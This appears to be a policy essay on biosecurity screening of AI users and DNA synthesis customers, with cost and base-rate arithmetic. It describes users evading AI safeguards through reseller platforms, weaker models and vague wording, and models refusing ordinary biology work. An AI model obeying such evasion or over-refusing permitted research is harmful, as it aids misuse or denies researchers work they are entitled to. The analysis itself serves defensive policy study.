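A developer can establish identity fairly well by comparing a passport with a live selfie. DNA companies often ask for less evidence. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes forms and guidance that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, wrote for these companies. Honest people can fail the basic checks on a new customer's email address, delivery address and name. Researchers at well-established universities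 in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, and anyone may share a name with somebody on a watchlist. When a customer orders a sequence of concern, IBBIS recommends stronger evidence, such as a video call, a government ID or a commercial identity service.

Evidence of affiliation, such as a staff page, goes out of date when people change jobs, and an impostor can exploit a real institution's reputation by inventing an institution with a similar name. Even a biosafety officer's approval may not list everyone on the project or every sequence they will use. In an early form, IBBIS asked all established institutions for this approval, but it then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including some that the Institut Pasteur and the vaccine funder CEPI support, have no formal approval process. IBBIS now accepts other evidence, such as proof that the institution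 is a legal entity and provides biosafety training.

Customers state their own purpose, and DNA companies say that many write only "research purposes", according to Carter and colleagues. A longer answer can be hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. IBBIS therefore advises companies to check that a customer's documents are recent, agree with each other and fit the sequence ordered. These checks would catch a careless liar, but someone who works in the field could prepare a consistent story.

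No document records a person's intent, so a reviewer has to infer it from other evidence. Scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company investigated, gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If a reviewer had asked one of them what an experiment was for, the answer could have been honest but wrong.

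### Three invented users

Suppose three people ask an AI model the same detailed question about a virus, and the developer asks each for evidence. The first is a student writing a dissertation from published papers who doesn't work in a laboratory. The second is a retired virologist who advises small companies from home. The third is a scientist with a senior post at a respected institute and an approved vaccine project, who secretly wants to make a virus more dangerous.

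| | Student | Independent researcher | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Valid passport | Valid passport | Valid passport |
| Affiliation | Enrolled at a university, with no laboratory or biosafety officer | None at present | Confirmed by the institute |
| Stated purpose | A dissertation, which a tutor can confirm | Consulting, with a client's letter and old publications | An approved project that fits the question |
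| Actual intent | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Likely result | A general answer or a refusal | A long review, and perhaps a refusal | Quick approval |

The scientist passes the check most easily, and all his documents are genuine. The biosafety officer who approved his project read the same description he sent to the developer, so her approval is no further evidence of his real aim.

Refusing the student can be defended if her question concerns laboratory procedure, because she has nowhere to use the answer and a general explanation would probably be enough for her dissertation. The retired virologist has a real need and can explain it, but OpenAI's biology programmes approve organisations rather than individuals, so he could get access only if a client applied.

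The check still makes misuse harder, because most people who might misuse the answer probably have no post at a respected institute, and getting one takes years. The check does not stop the few who already have one.

### Using AI to check customers

A thorough legitimacy check takes skilled labour. In *AI to screen DNA orders*, Acelas reports that a flagged order can take trained staff several hours, and cites a 2015 estimate that companies spent 87 per cent of their screening time following up flagged orders.

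Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, tested whether AI models could do part of this work. They gave each model a customer's name, institution and email address, along with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The model had five tasks:

- confirm that the customer belonged to the institution;
- confirm that the institution was a genuine life sciences organisation;
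- confirm that the email domain belonged to the institution;
- look for the customer and the institution on sanctions lists;
- find earlier work by either of them that related to the order.

The researchers based 41 customer profiles on real scientists, whose details they removed before publishing the data. Twenty-seven were academics or company employees with a documented link to work on sequences of concern. Seven more had done such work at institutions on an American restricted list. The other seven had worked only on sequences that raise no concern, so a good reviewer should have noticed that their orders didn't fit their records. Twelve of the scientists were in China, six in the United States, seven in Europe or Australia, and sixteen elsewhere.

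The team tested five models, first with web search alone and then with four more tools for searching publications and sanctions lists. It left out several others, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. For comparison, two of the paper's coauthors who had worked on customer screening split the work of checking the profiles.

On the first four tasks, the best configuration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the additional tools, made the right decision 90.2 per cent of the time, and the human reviewers 89.0 per cent. Across 41 customers, they differed by about two decisions in 164, which is far too few to show that either was better. The AI check took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18 per customer, including $1.08 for a person to read the results and decide about the order. The human reviewers took 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer.

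These savings apply to searching public records and making a first decision. They don't cover the correspondence that follows if the reviewer wants more evidence, which can take much longer. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate of £73 per flagged order for the whole legitimacy check.

Even at 90 per cent accuracy, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong result across the four tasks if errors were independent. In practice, errors probably cluster among people with unusual or sparse records. The study provides little evidence about them, because the team found its customers through publications, patents and news articles. Students, technicians and employees of very new companies often appear in none of these sources, and Acelas and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower for them.

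No customer in the main test was lying, but the team also tried one fabricated customer, whose invented company had a name and web address much like those of a real biotech firm. All ten configurations caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the invented company, mostly because they found accurate information about the real firm.

The study makes a good case for using AI to gather evidence about affiliation. Acelas and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the same method to vet people who want to use models with biological capabilities. The method would help less with establishing purpose. Only the search for earlier work relates to purpose, and none of the five tasks tested intent.

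### Tests of companies' checks

A check can also fail because nobody carries it out. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to order a very short piece of the smallpox genome, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

In the best-known recent test, in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, in disguised form, from 38 companies, and 36 supplied it. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that the orders came from an organisation that does no experiments and asked for delivery to an office without a laboratory. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

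The International Gene Synthesis Consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew that the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Both sides may have the facts right. If the companies relied on the connection with MIT, the test shows that a famous affiliation can be enough to get an order shipped to an office, but not that the companies would have sent the same DNA to a customer they knew nothing about.

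Other tests also suggest that companies often ask too little. In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that its staff received a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome at a shared office in 2025 and were asked no questions. It adds that several unpublished studies have found screening across the industry inadequate.

NIST, the agency that will write the new American standards, had better results with its own purchases. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes twelve orders, starting in June 2025, for viral sequences the agency needed for work on diagnostic tests. In nine cases the company followed up with NIST before supplying anything. In the other three it didn't, because it had not screened the order, had judged the sequence safe or had recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Since NIST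 had no need to lie about who it was, the orders showed how often companies ask questions but not whether they would detect false answers.

*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a more varied test. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned to send companies orders from customers with different attributes in 2024 and 2025, and study how the companies followed up. An AI developer could test its access programme the same way, using some applicants who claim false affiliations. But a tester who played the scientist with a concealed aim would need genuine documents and a plausible project, and would almost certainly pass.

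### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes real scientists who concealed information from the company. In all five of the report's biology cases, users had got round Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude. The report does not name the institutions or countries, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that might help vaccine research or make the virus more harmful. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the application listed a military research institute as the site of the work. That military link was enough for Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

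The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform used a service under which Anthropic kept no record of the conversations, and it could send questions to another company's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit papers or other documents that came out of it.

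Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher who had spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also create a dangerous strain. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution but hid their location and used an anonymous email address. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. The data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

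Another account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to write an entire grant application for a state-linked infectious disease laboratory. The project's stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus in the family that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block the work, partly because of that aim, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure shared with a group of accounts it had already banned.

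The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher catalogued animal venoms and built a system for designing new molecules from them, with the explicit goal of finding painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also have designed harmful molecules. The work had state support, and international assessments had already raised concerns about that class of toxins in the researcher's country. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, mostly for stated medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

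Anthropic's classifier let most of the toxin work through. The company had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its rules on supported regions.

Anthropic could not determine the purpose of the scientists' chikungunya project because the same research could have served medicine or weapons. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," said Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company erred on the side of caution because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who read the report before publication, described the users as state-sponsored weapons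 developers, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

### What concealment reveals

These cases are awkward for any rule that requires credentials after a flag, because several of the scientists could probably have supplied genuine ones. A real post and grant would have confirmed that the project existed, but would not have shown the developer what a military institute or a government wanted from it.

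Anthropic never had to determine the users' purpose, because they had concealed other things. A developer can prove that a user gave a false location much more easily than it can prove a harmful aim, and the false location breaks the rules whatever the user's aim. Carter and colleagues similarly propose that every DNA synthesis company ask further questions of a customer who tries to remain anonymous.

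Concealment is a fair reason to ban an account, but it is weaker evidence of harmful intent when many people with harmless aims conceal the same thing. Where Anthropic offers no service, everyone who uses Claude has to hide where they are, including people with harmless projects. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

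Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 scientists have a harmful aim. If all 1,000 have to hide their location to use a service, the developer learns nothing from a false location, and the chance that a scientist who gives one has a harmful aim stays at 1 per cent. In a country where the service is available, perhaps half of the harmful scientists and 5 per cent of the others would hide their location. About 9 per cent of the scientists with a false location would then have a harmful aim. The developer would have good reason to question them, but most would have no harmful aim.

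The researcher who kept the toxins' identities vague was hiding the subject of the work as well as a location, which is more telling than hiding a location alone. Even that could have an innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished results.

Identity checks would probably have exposed some of the false locations in Anthropic's cases. They would have worked less well against the resellers, because the person who passes the check is not the one asking the questions. The operator of the chikungunya platform was using accounts under new identities within weeks of the ban.

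Anthropic concluded that in highly technical dual-use work "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants to combine classifiers with evidence about accounts and institutions, keep enough data to notice misuse, and reserve its most advanced biological capabilities for approved users. These measures would exclude many of the people in its five cases. But the invented scientist works in a supported country under his own name, so Anthropic would find no false location or anonymous email address.

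A record of the scientist's questions might still deter him. IFP compares the deterrent effect of customer checks to that of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. But the scientist would have little to fear if every question he needed to ask also fitted his approved project.

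## What happens after a flag, and what checks cost honest users

A DNA company can take a week over its checks because it doesn't ship the order until they finish. The scientist at the diagnostics company got his order several days late but had little other trouble. A chatbot user expects an answer in seconds, so the developer has to respond to a flag before any person has looked at it.

### The possible responses

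The responses below run from the mildest to the most severe. Developers often combine them.

| Response | What a dangerous user may already have | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and log | The full answer | Some privacy |
| Answer in less detail | The general science | The practical detail |
| Use a weaker model | Whatever the weaker model knows and will tell him | A better answer |
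| Withhold until verified | Earlier answers that raised no flag | Time, and the answer itself if the check fails |
| Suspend the account | Every answer before the suspension | The whole service, including unrelated work |
| Report to the authorities | Every answer before the report | Privacy, and possibly liberty |

Answering a flagged query and logging it suits users the developer already knows, such as an approved laboratory, because a reviewer can ask about an odd question the next day. An anonymous user may already have left with the answer. A short delay helps a little. OpenAI tells companies that build on its models that it may hold back the start of an answer while it runs more checks, and the user sees nothing if the checks fail. A delay of a few seconds matters little once but adds up for people who work on biology all day. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted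 Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a diabetes researcher complained of a pause at every turn of every conversation.

OpenAI usually gives only a general answer to dual-use questions in biology. This is the yellow level of what Teran calls a traffic-light system in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. A student loses very little by getting only a general answer, but a vaccine developer already knows the general science and needs the details that such an answer leaves out.

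In October 2026, OpenAI also said that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious in other conversations with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The change concerns violence in general, but a biology filter could use earlier chats in the same way. This creates a new kind of mistake, because a novelist who spends an evening plotting a fictional poisoning might get vaguer answers about medicines the next day and never learn why. OpenAI did not define the warning signs and said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

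*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports a harsher step in the same announcement. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

Sending a question to a weaker model protects the public only to the extent that the model has less knowledge or refuses more often. Anthropic's Fable models now pass blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's help pages. An honest user can tolerate the switch if she knows about it, because she can treat the answer with more caution or look elsewhere. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic told users about switches in biology and cybersecurity but switched models silently for some requests about building advanced AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that researchers objected,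 and that within days the company made those switches visible too and apologised.

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can target fewer requests and make fewer mistakes. The same trade-off exists in biology. If users are notified, an honest scientist learns why the answer is poor and how to complain, but an attacker also learns that the last question crossed a line. The notice still seems worth giving, since a scientist who unknowingly relies on a degraded answer could waste weeks in the laboratory.

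Withholding the answer until the user verifies is the response most like holding a DNA order. It works only if there is a check the user is eligible to take. The researcher who started the forum thread had left Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, working overnight before a deadline in August. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so someone working alone cannot get access through it.

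Suspending an account usually involves human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that trained staff review a flagged account, looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, and a ban can extend to the person's other accounts. The review makes a mistaken ban less likely than a mistaken refusal, but a mistaken ban harms the user far more because it cuts off help with everything, including tax questions and language lessons as well as biology.

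### Warnings and cut-offs for business customers

OpenAI has a separate procedure for companies that use its API, which it introduced with GPT-5 and currently applies to risky biology and chemistry. Classifiers sort each request by risk. If a company's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the company's access to the model.

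Suppose a company runs a homework app for 50,000 pupils, and one of them keeps asking about weapons. The warning gives the company a week to find the pupil. Without it, the other 49,999 could lose the app because of one pupil's questions. The pupil can keep asking during that week, but OpenAI's monitors can still block individual answers, which reduces the risk of waiting.

If the company attaches a safety identifier to each pupil's requests, OpenAI can block only that pupil when it is highly confident that the pupil has broken the rules. OpenAI recommends that companies make the identifier by scrambling the user's email address or account number, so that OpenAI doesn't need to learn anyone's name. OpenAI has to rely on the company to stop a blocked pupil from opening another account.

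OpenAI also says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A company that receives a warning can investigate and fix the problem, but a pupil blocked by mistake has no way to correct it. An irreversible block may be tolerable for somebody who asked outright for a weapon, but suspicion is a poor basis for one, and the procedure also covers "suspicious" activity in biology.

### The users OpenAI did not report

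On 25 July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of people had done so since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that specialists in biology and counterterrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

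OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology when it released the model in August 2025, and employees kept finding problematic answers afterwards. The company detected and suspended the accounts involved, but only after some users had received instructions, which a suspension cannot take back.

OpenAI reported none of the cases to the authorities. American law did not require it to, and no federal statute obliges an AI company to report a user who asks how to make a weapon. Neither The Decoder nor CybersecAsia gives OpenAI's explanation, but its general policy suggests that it probably judged the cases to fall short of its threshold for reporting. In 2025 the company said it might involve the police in "egregious cases", as BGR reported, and under the April 2026 policy it notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

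OpenAI's employees had already disagreed about when to report users to the authorities. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, an earlier *Journal* report on violent users in general found that some staff wanted to alert the authorities in more than the 15 to 30 cases OpenAI typically referred each year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. There was also disagreement about how often the models should refuse requests. Executives reportedly told staff that too many refusals would block health researchers.

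A reasonable argument against reporting is that some of these users may only have been testing the system. CybersecAsia says it remains unclear whether similar requests reported at other AI companies were tests. A bored teenager or a journalist might type the same request as a poisoner, and a police visit is a heavy penalty for someone who was only curious. The argument is weaker for people who asked for complete instructions and got them. The police can sometimes find out whether such a person has also bought equipment, which OpenAI cannot do.

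A DNA company that followed the 2023 federal guidance would have acted sooner, because it would call the FBI about any concern the customer's answers didn't resolve, whether or not an attack seemed imminent. OpenAI set a higher threshold for calling the police, even though it had already given these users what they asked for.

Imminence is also a poor test for biology. A man who writes that he will attack a school on Friday poses an imminent threat, but OpenAI estimates that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated help. OpenAI's criteria are flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, a method or a date, but reviewers still have to look for imminence, which may not be apparent until a biological project is well advanced.

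AI developers could use the same question that the DNA company asks before it calls the FBI. If a flagged user gave a false employer, investigators would have stronger evidence than an alarming query. Silence would be weaker evidence than it is in DNA synthesis, because many innocent people would close a chatbot that asked them to explain themselves, whereas it is unusual for a customer to stop answering emails about a gene they have paid for.

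Congress may make some reporting by AI companies mandatory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological threats, to the authorities within seven days. Whether one user's conversation would count as an incident depends on the definitions and how regulators interpret them.

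### Two hundred referrals in three months

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. If OpenAI counts referrals the way the *Journal* did, that yearly rate is more than 25 times the top of the earlier range. A few hundred biology cases over a year would not have overwhelmed a company that now makes this many referrals.

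The number shows that OpenAI is reporting more people, but not whether it is reporting the right ones. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The company also did not say how many referrals, if any, concerned biology. It has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these figures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat.

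OpenAI offered examples to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

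The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man spent nearly eight weeks in custody. The lawyer's complaint matters either way, because a message can read very differently beside the reply that prompted it. A developer that reports a biology user should send the whole exchange and any evidence it has that the user's work is legitimate.

### Blocked work

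The milder responses affect far more people. In the forum thread, a virologist in Taiwan says the system blocked a question about changes in acidity inside infected cells. Another user wanted only proofreading for a finished manuscript. A doctoral student in the United States with five years in immunology reports being "limited for half of my work". The student's department sponsors a subscription to one of the most expensive plans.

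People post in such a thread because something has gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often the filters block ordinary biology. They may also be wrong about why they were blocked. The virologist assumes that the system reacts to words like "virus" and "replication", although OpenAI's second stage is a model that analyzes the text. A survey of working biologists would be better evidence, especially if it covered how much time they lost to a block and whether they found the answer elsewhere.

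The complaints do show a problem that refusal rates don't measure. A researcher who can't predict when the tool will stop can't rely on it before a deadline, even if it rarely stops. Several people in the thread were considering switching to a competitor. Some may find one that answers their questions with fewer safeguards, which wouldn't improve biosecurity.

### Failed checks and appeals

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme shows how the check itself can go wrong. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, another forum thread, users describe losing access months after verifying, or completing every step only to be sent back to the start. One says support staff asked for screen recordings containing highly sensitive information. OpenAI eventually replied that, while fixing a technical fault in the verification process, it had removed access from the affected individual accounts. "This was our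 error," it wrote. The users had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

People whom the check rejected outright were worse off. OpenAI replied that a denied verification "currently does not support retries or appeals", and that support staff cannot explain or change the decision. By contrast, the hobbyist in the federal guidance on DNA, who raised a red flag, received her order because she sent more evidence and a person read it.

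Banned users generally can appeal. Anthropic publishes figures for all causes together, in Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025 and Anthropic (2026) for the second:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

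About one appeal in thirty succeeded. Almost all the bans may have been correct, since many probably fell on spammers and people in unsupported countries, or reviewers may have been reluctant to reverse them. The totals can't distinguish these explanations. Most banned users never appealed, and some may have been innocent but thought an appeal was hopeless. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* has warned users that replies are taking longer than normal.

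The figures also leave out most of the people in the forum threads, who lost answers but kept their accounts. Users in the European Union have somewhat stronger rights. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says they can challenge some moderation decisions through an internal complaints process, and the law also allows disputes to be settled out of court. Both routes are probably too slow for a biologist who needs an answer the same day.

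### People without the right institution

The virologist in Taiwan does have an institution, but it has no organisational account with OpenAI and no budget for one. Researchers there pay for their own subscriptions, and OpenAI's biology programme is not open to them. The researcher with the August deadline makes a similar point about Brazil, where laboratories already struggle to get software and reagents. A programme built around corporate contracts may widen the gap between these laboratories and better-resourced ones, which AI tools could otherwise narrow.

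Requiring documents excludes other people, who may include well-qualified scientists with no document the developer will accept. Some Claude users reported bans after they verified with Russian identity documents, and some countries don't issue the biosafety certificates that Wybitul's design relies on.

The forum users suggest reasonable remedies. The virologist would like OpenAI to look at a staff web page, an institutional ID and a work email address. The doctoral student proposes vetting individuals yearly through a background check, proof of work in the field, a publication search and a questionnaire. AI models can already do much of the searching cheaply, as Acelas and colleagues found with customers ordering synthetic DNA.

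Cost is therefore a weak reason to turn individuals away, and their lack of accountability is a better one. An approved organisation has someone who can suspend a scientist, inspect the laboratory and answer the developer's questions, while an individual, even one with a good publication record, does not. A developer could give verified individuals less access than it gives organisations, but still much more than none.

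### Names attached to questions

A conversation about a virus becomes more sensitive once the developer knows who the user is. It could reveal a scientist's unpublished results to a competitor, or make ordinary research look sinister to a police officer who doesn't know the field. DNA companies keep similar records, but an order form contains a sequence and a delivery address, while a chatbot's records may also contain the scientist's worries about her health, marriage and employer.

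Governments already ask for these records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, of which 146 sought content that users had written or received and 28 were emergency requests. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 309 requests and disclosed data in response to 209. These numbers are small for a service of this size, but they are growing quickly, and a verified name would make each disclosure more revealing than an email address does.

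### How the burdens fall under each rule

Universal verification would expose every user to the problems with documents and privacy. At present, a person whose passport the system rejects loses a specialised security tool, or access to an account that had already been flagged. If every user had to verify, that person would also lose help with essays and spreadsheets, and a denial without appeal would be much harder to defend. The developer would also have a name linked to every question about an illness or a divorce.

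Checks triggered by flags leave most users alone and put the burden on people who work in biology. A virologist might be interrupted many times a month, and reviewers might read her conversations because of her profession. The developer would hold fewer identity documents, but those documents would belong to the people whose questions look worst out of context.

A capability gate puts the delay before the work begins, so a scientist can plan for it. The gate is hardest on people like the retired virologist, who have the knowledge and a good reason to ask but no organisation to apply through.

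Universal verification would do little to reduce wrongful blocks, because the developer would still have to flag dangerous questions. Knowing a user's name might help a reviewer settle a case faster. But the virologist would have handed over her passport in advance, and she would still see the same notice in the middle of her work until a reviewer settled her case.

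## The three rules compared in numbers

The example below applies the three rules to the same users, with the same check, so that their burdens and benefits are easier to compare. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real service.

### One million users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, and 100 of them are dangerous, meaning they want its help to cause serious biological harm. A check costs $2, about the price Wybitul gives for an identity check. It stops half of the dangerous users who face it and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the honest ones. Over a year, flags trigger checks on 1 per cent of honest users and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. A capability gate checks 5 per cent of honest users and 90 per cent of dangerous ones, because dangerous users are more likely to want the restricted functions. Universal verification checks everybody.

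Under the flag rule, the developer checks 1 per cent of 999,900 honest users, which is 9,999 people, and 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. That makes 10,059 checks. Half of the 60 dangerous users fail, and so do about 1,000 of the honest ones. The same arithmetic gives the other two rows:

| Rule | Checks | Cost of checks | Dangerous users stopped | Honest users failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-triggered checking | 10,059 | $20,118 | 30 | about 1,000 |
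| Capability gate | 50,085 | $100,170 | 45 | about 5,000 |
| Universal verification | 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 50 | about 100,000 |

Universal verification stops the largest number of dangerous users, but the last few are very expensive to stop. With flags, the developer spends about $670 for each dangerous user it stops, and 33 honest people fail verification. Moving from flags to the gate stops 15 more dangerous users. For each of them, the developer spends about $5,300 more and another 267 honest people fail. Moving from the gate to universal verification stops only five more, and for each of those the developer spends about $380,000 more and another 19,000 honest people fail.

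The 10 per cent failure rate may be too low. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five services that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 genuine participants. Four of the services wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 per cent of them, and the fifth rejected 53.1 per cent. With the fifth service, universal verification would reject about 531,000 honest users. Failure rates could be lower in practice, because the participants never learned whether they had failed and so couldn't try again as a real customer would. A second try would help people who had taken a blurred photograph, but would do less for people whom a service tends to misjudge. One of the five services rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

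The example also assumes the same cheap check for every rule, which puts the narrower rules at a disadvantage. A developer willing to spend $2 million on universal verification could instead spend almost $200 on each flagged user, enough for a legitimacy check. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes about €100 for each flagged DNA order and notes that some companies cite $20. If the better check stopped 84 per cent of the dangerous users who faced it, checking only flagged users would also stop 50 people, with about one per cent as many checks. It is unclear whether any check can do that well, because the invented scientist with the approved vaccine project would pass an expensive check as easily as a cheap one.

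### Why nearly every flagged user is honest

Of the 10,059 users who raise a flag, 60 are dangerous, or about one in 168. This surprises many people, because a dangerous user in this example is 60 times as likely to raise a flag as an honest one.

Few flagged users are dangerous because the base rate, the share of dangerous people in the whole population, is only one in 10,000. A flag multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by 60, from 1 to 9,999 up to about 1 to 167. For half of the flagged users to be dangerous, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.006 per cent, or about 60 honest people in the million.

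A failed check raises the chance that a flagged user is dangerous slightly further, to about 3 per cent. About 1,030 flagged users fail, and 30 of them are dangerous. Under universal verification, about 100,000 users fail and 50 of them are dangerous, or 0.05 per cent. Under either rule, a developer that reported every failure to the police would almost always be reporting honest people.

Because of base rates, flags also look more accurate in tests than they will be in practice. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. One part of their benchmark has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. If a monitor flagged 60 per cent of the harmful tasks and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, 98 per cent of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore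 avoid measures that change with how common misuse is, and report the share of harmful cases a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate.

A system that requires several warning signs before flagging someone can still flag many innocent people if it watches enough signals. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 signals, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular signals is about one in 30 decillion (a 3 followed by 34 zeros). But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people, because the average person matches five signals by chance and some match 15 or more.

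The problem grows with the amount of data. By the same calculation, a system with 2,000 signals and the same threshold of 15 would flag more than 80,000 innocent people. An AI developer that judges accounts on their whole history would have to keep raising its threshold as the histories grew. Pollanen assumes that matches are independent, which understates the problem here, because a working virologist would match many biology signals at once.

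The same calculation applies to DNA companies. The compliance experts whom RAND consulted predicted that mandatory screening in the EU would flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of orders, and that companies would release 95 to 99 per cent of the flagged orders after review.

### The formulas

Other numbers can go into the same calculation. Let N be the number of users and d the share of them who are dangerous. A rule checks a share h of the honest users and a share a of the dangerous ones. Each check costs c, stops a share s of the dangerous users who face it, and fails a share f of the honest ones. Then:

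- checks = N × [(1 − d)h + da]
- dangerous users stopped = N × d × a × s
- honest users failed = N × (1 − d) × h × f
- share of checked users who are dangerous = da ÷ [da + (1 − d)h]

Choosing between rules takes two more values. V is the expected harm that the developer prevents by stopping one dangerous user, and L is the loss to one honest user who fails the check. A broader rule is worth its added cost if:

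V × (extra dangerous users stopped) > c × (extra checks) + L × (extra honest users failed)

When dangerous users are rare, this is very nearly the same as:

V > [(c + fL) ÷ (ds)] × (Δh ÷ Δa)

Here Δh and Δa are the additional shares of honest and dangerous users that the broader rule reaches. The first bracket depends on the check and on how rare dangerous users are, while the last term, Δh ÷ Δa, depends on how well the broader rule targets dangerous users. That term is 0.04 ÷ 0.30, or 0.13, for the step from flags to the gate, and 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, for the step from the gate to universal verification. In this example, a developer needs to value stopping each dangerous user about 70 times as highly to justify the second step as to justify the first.

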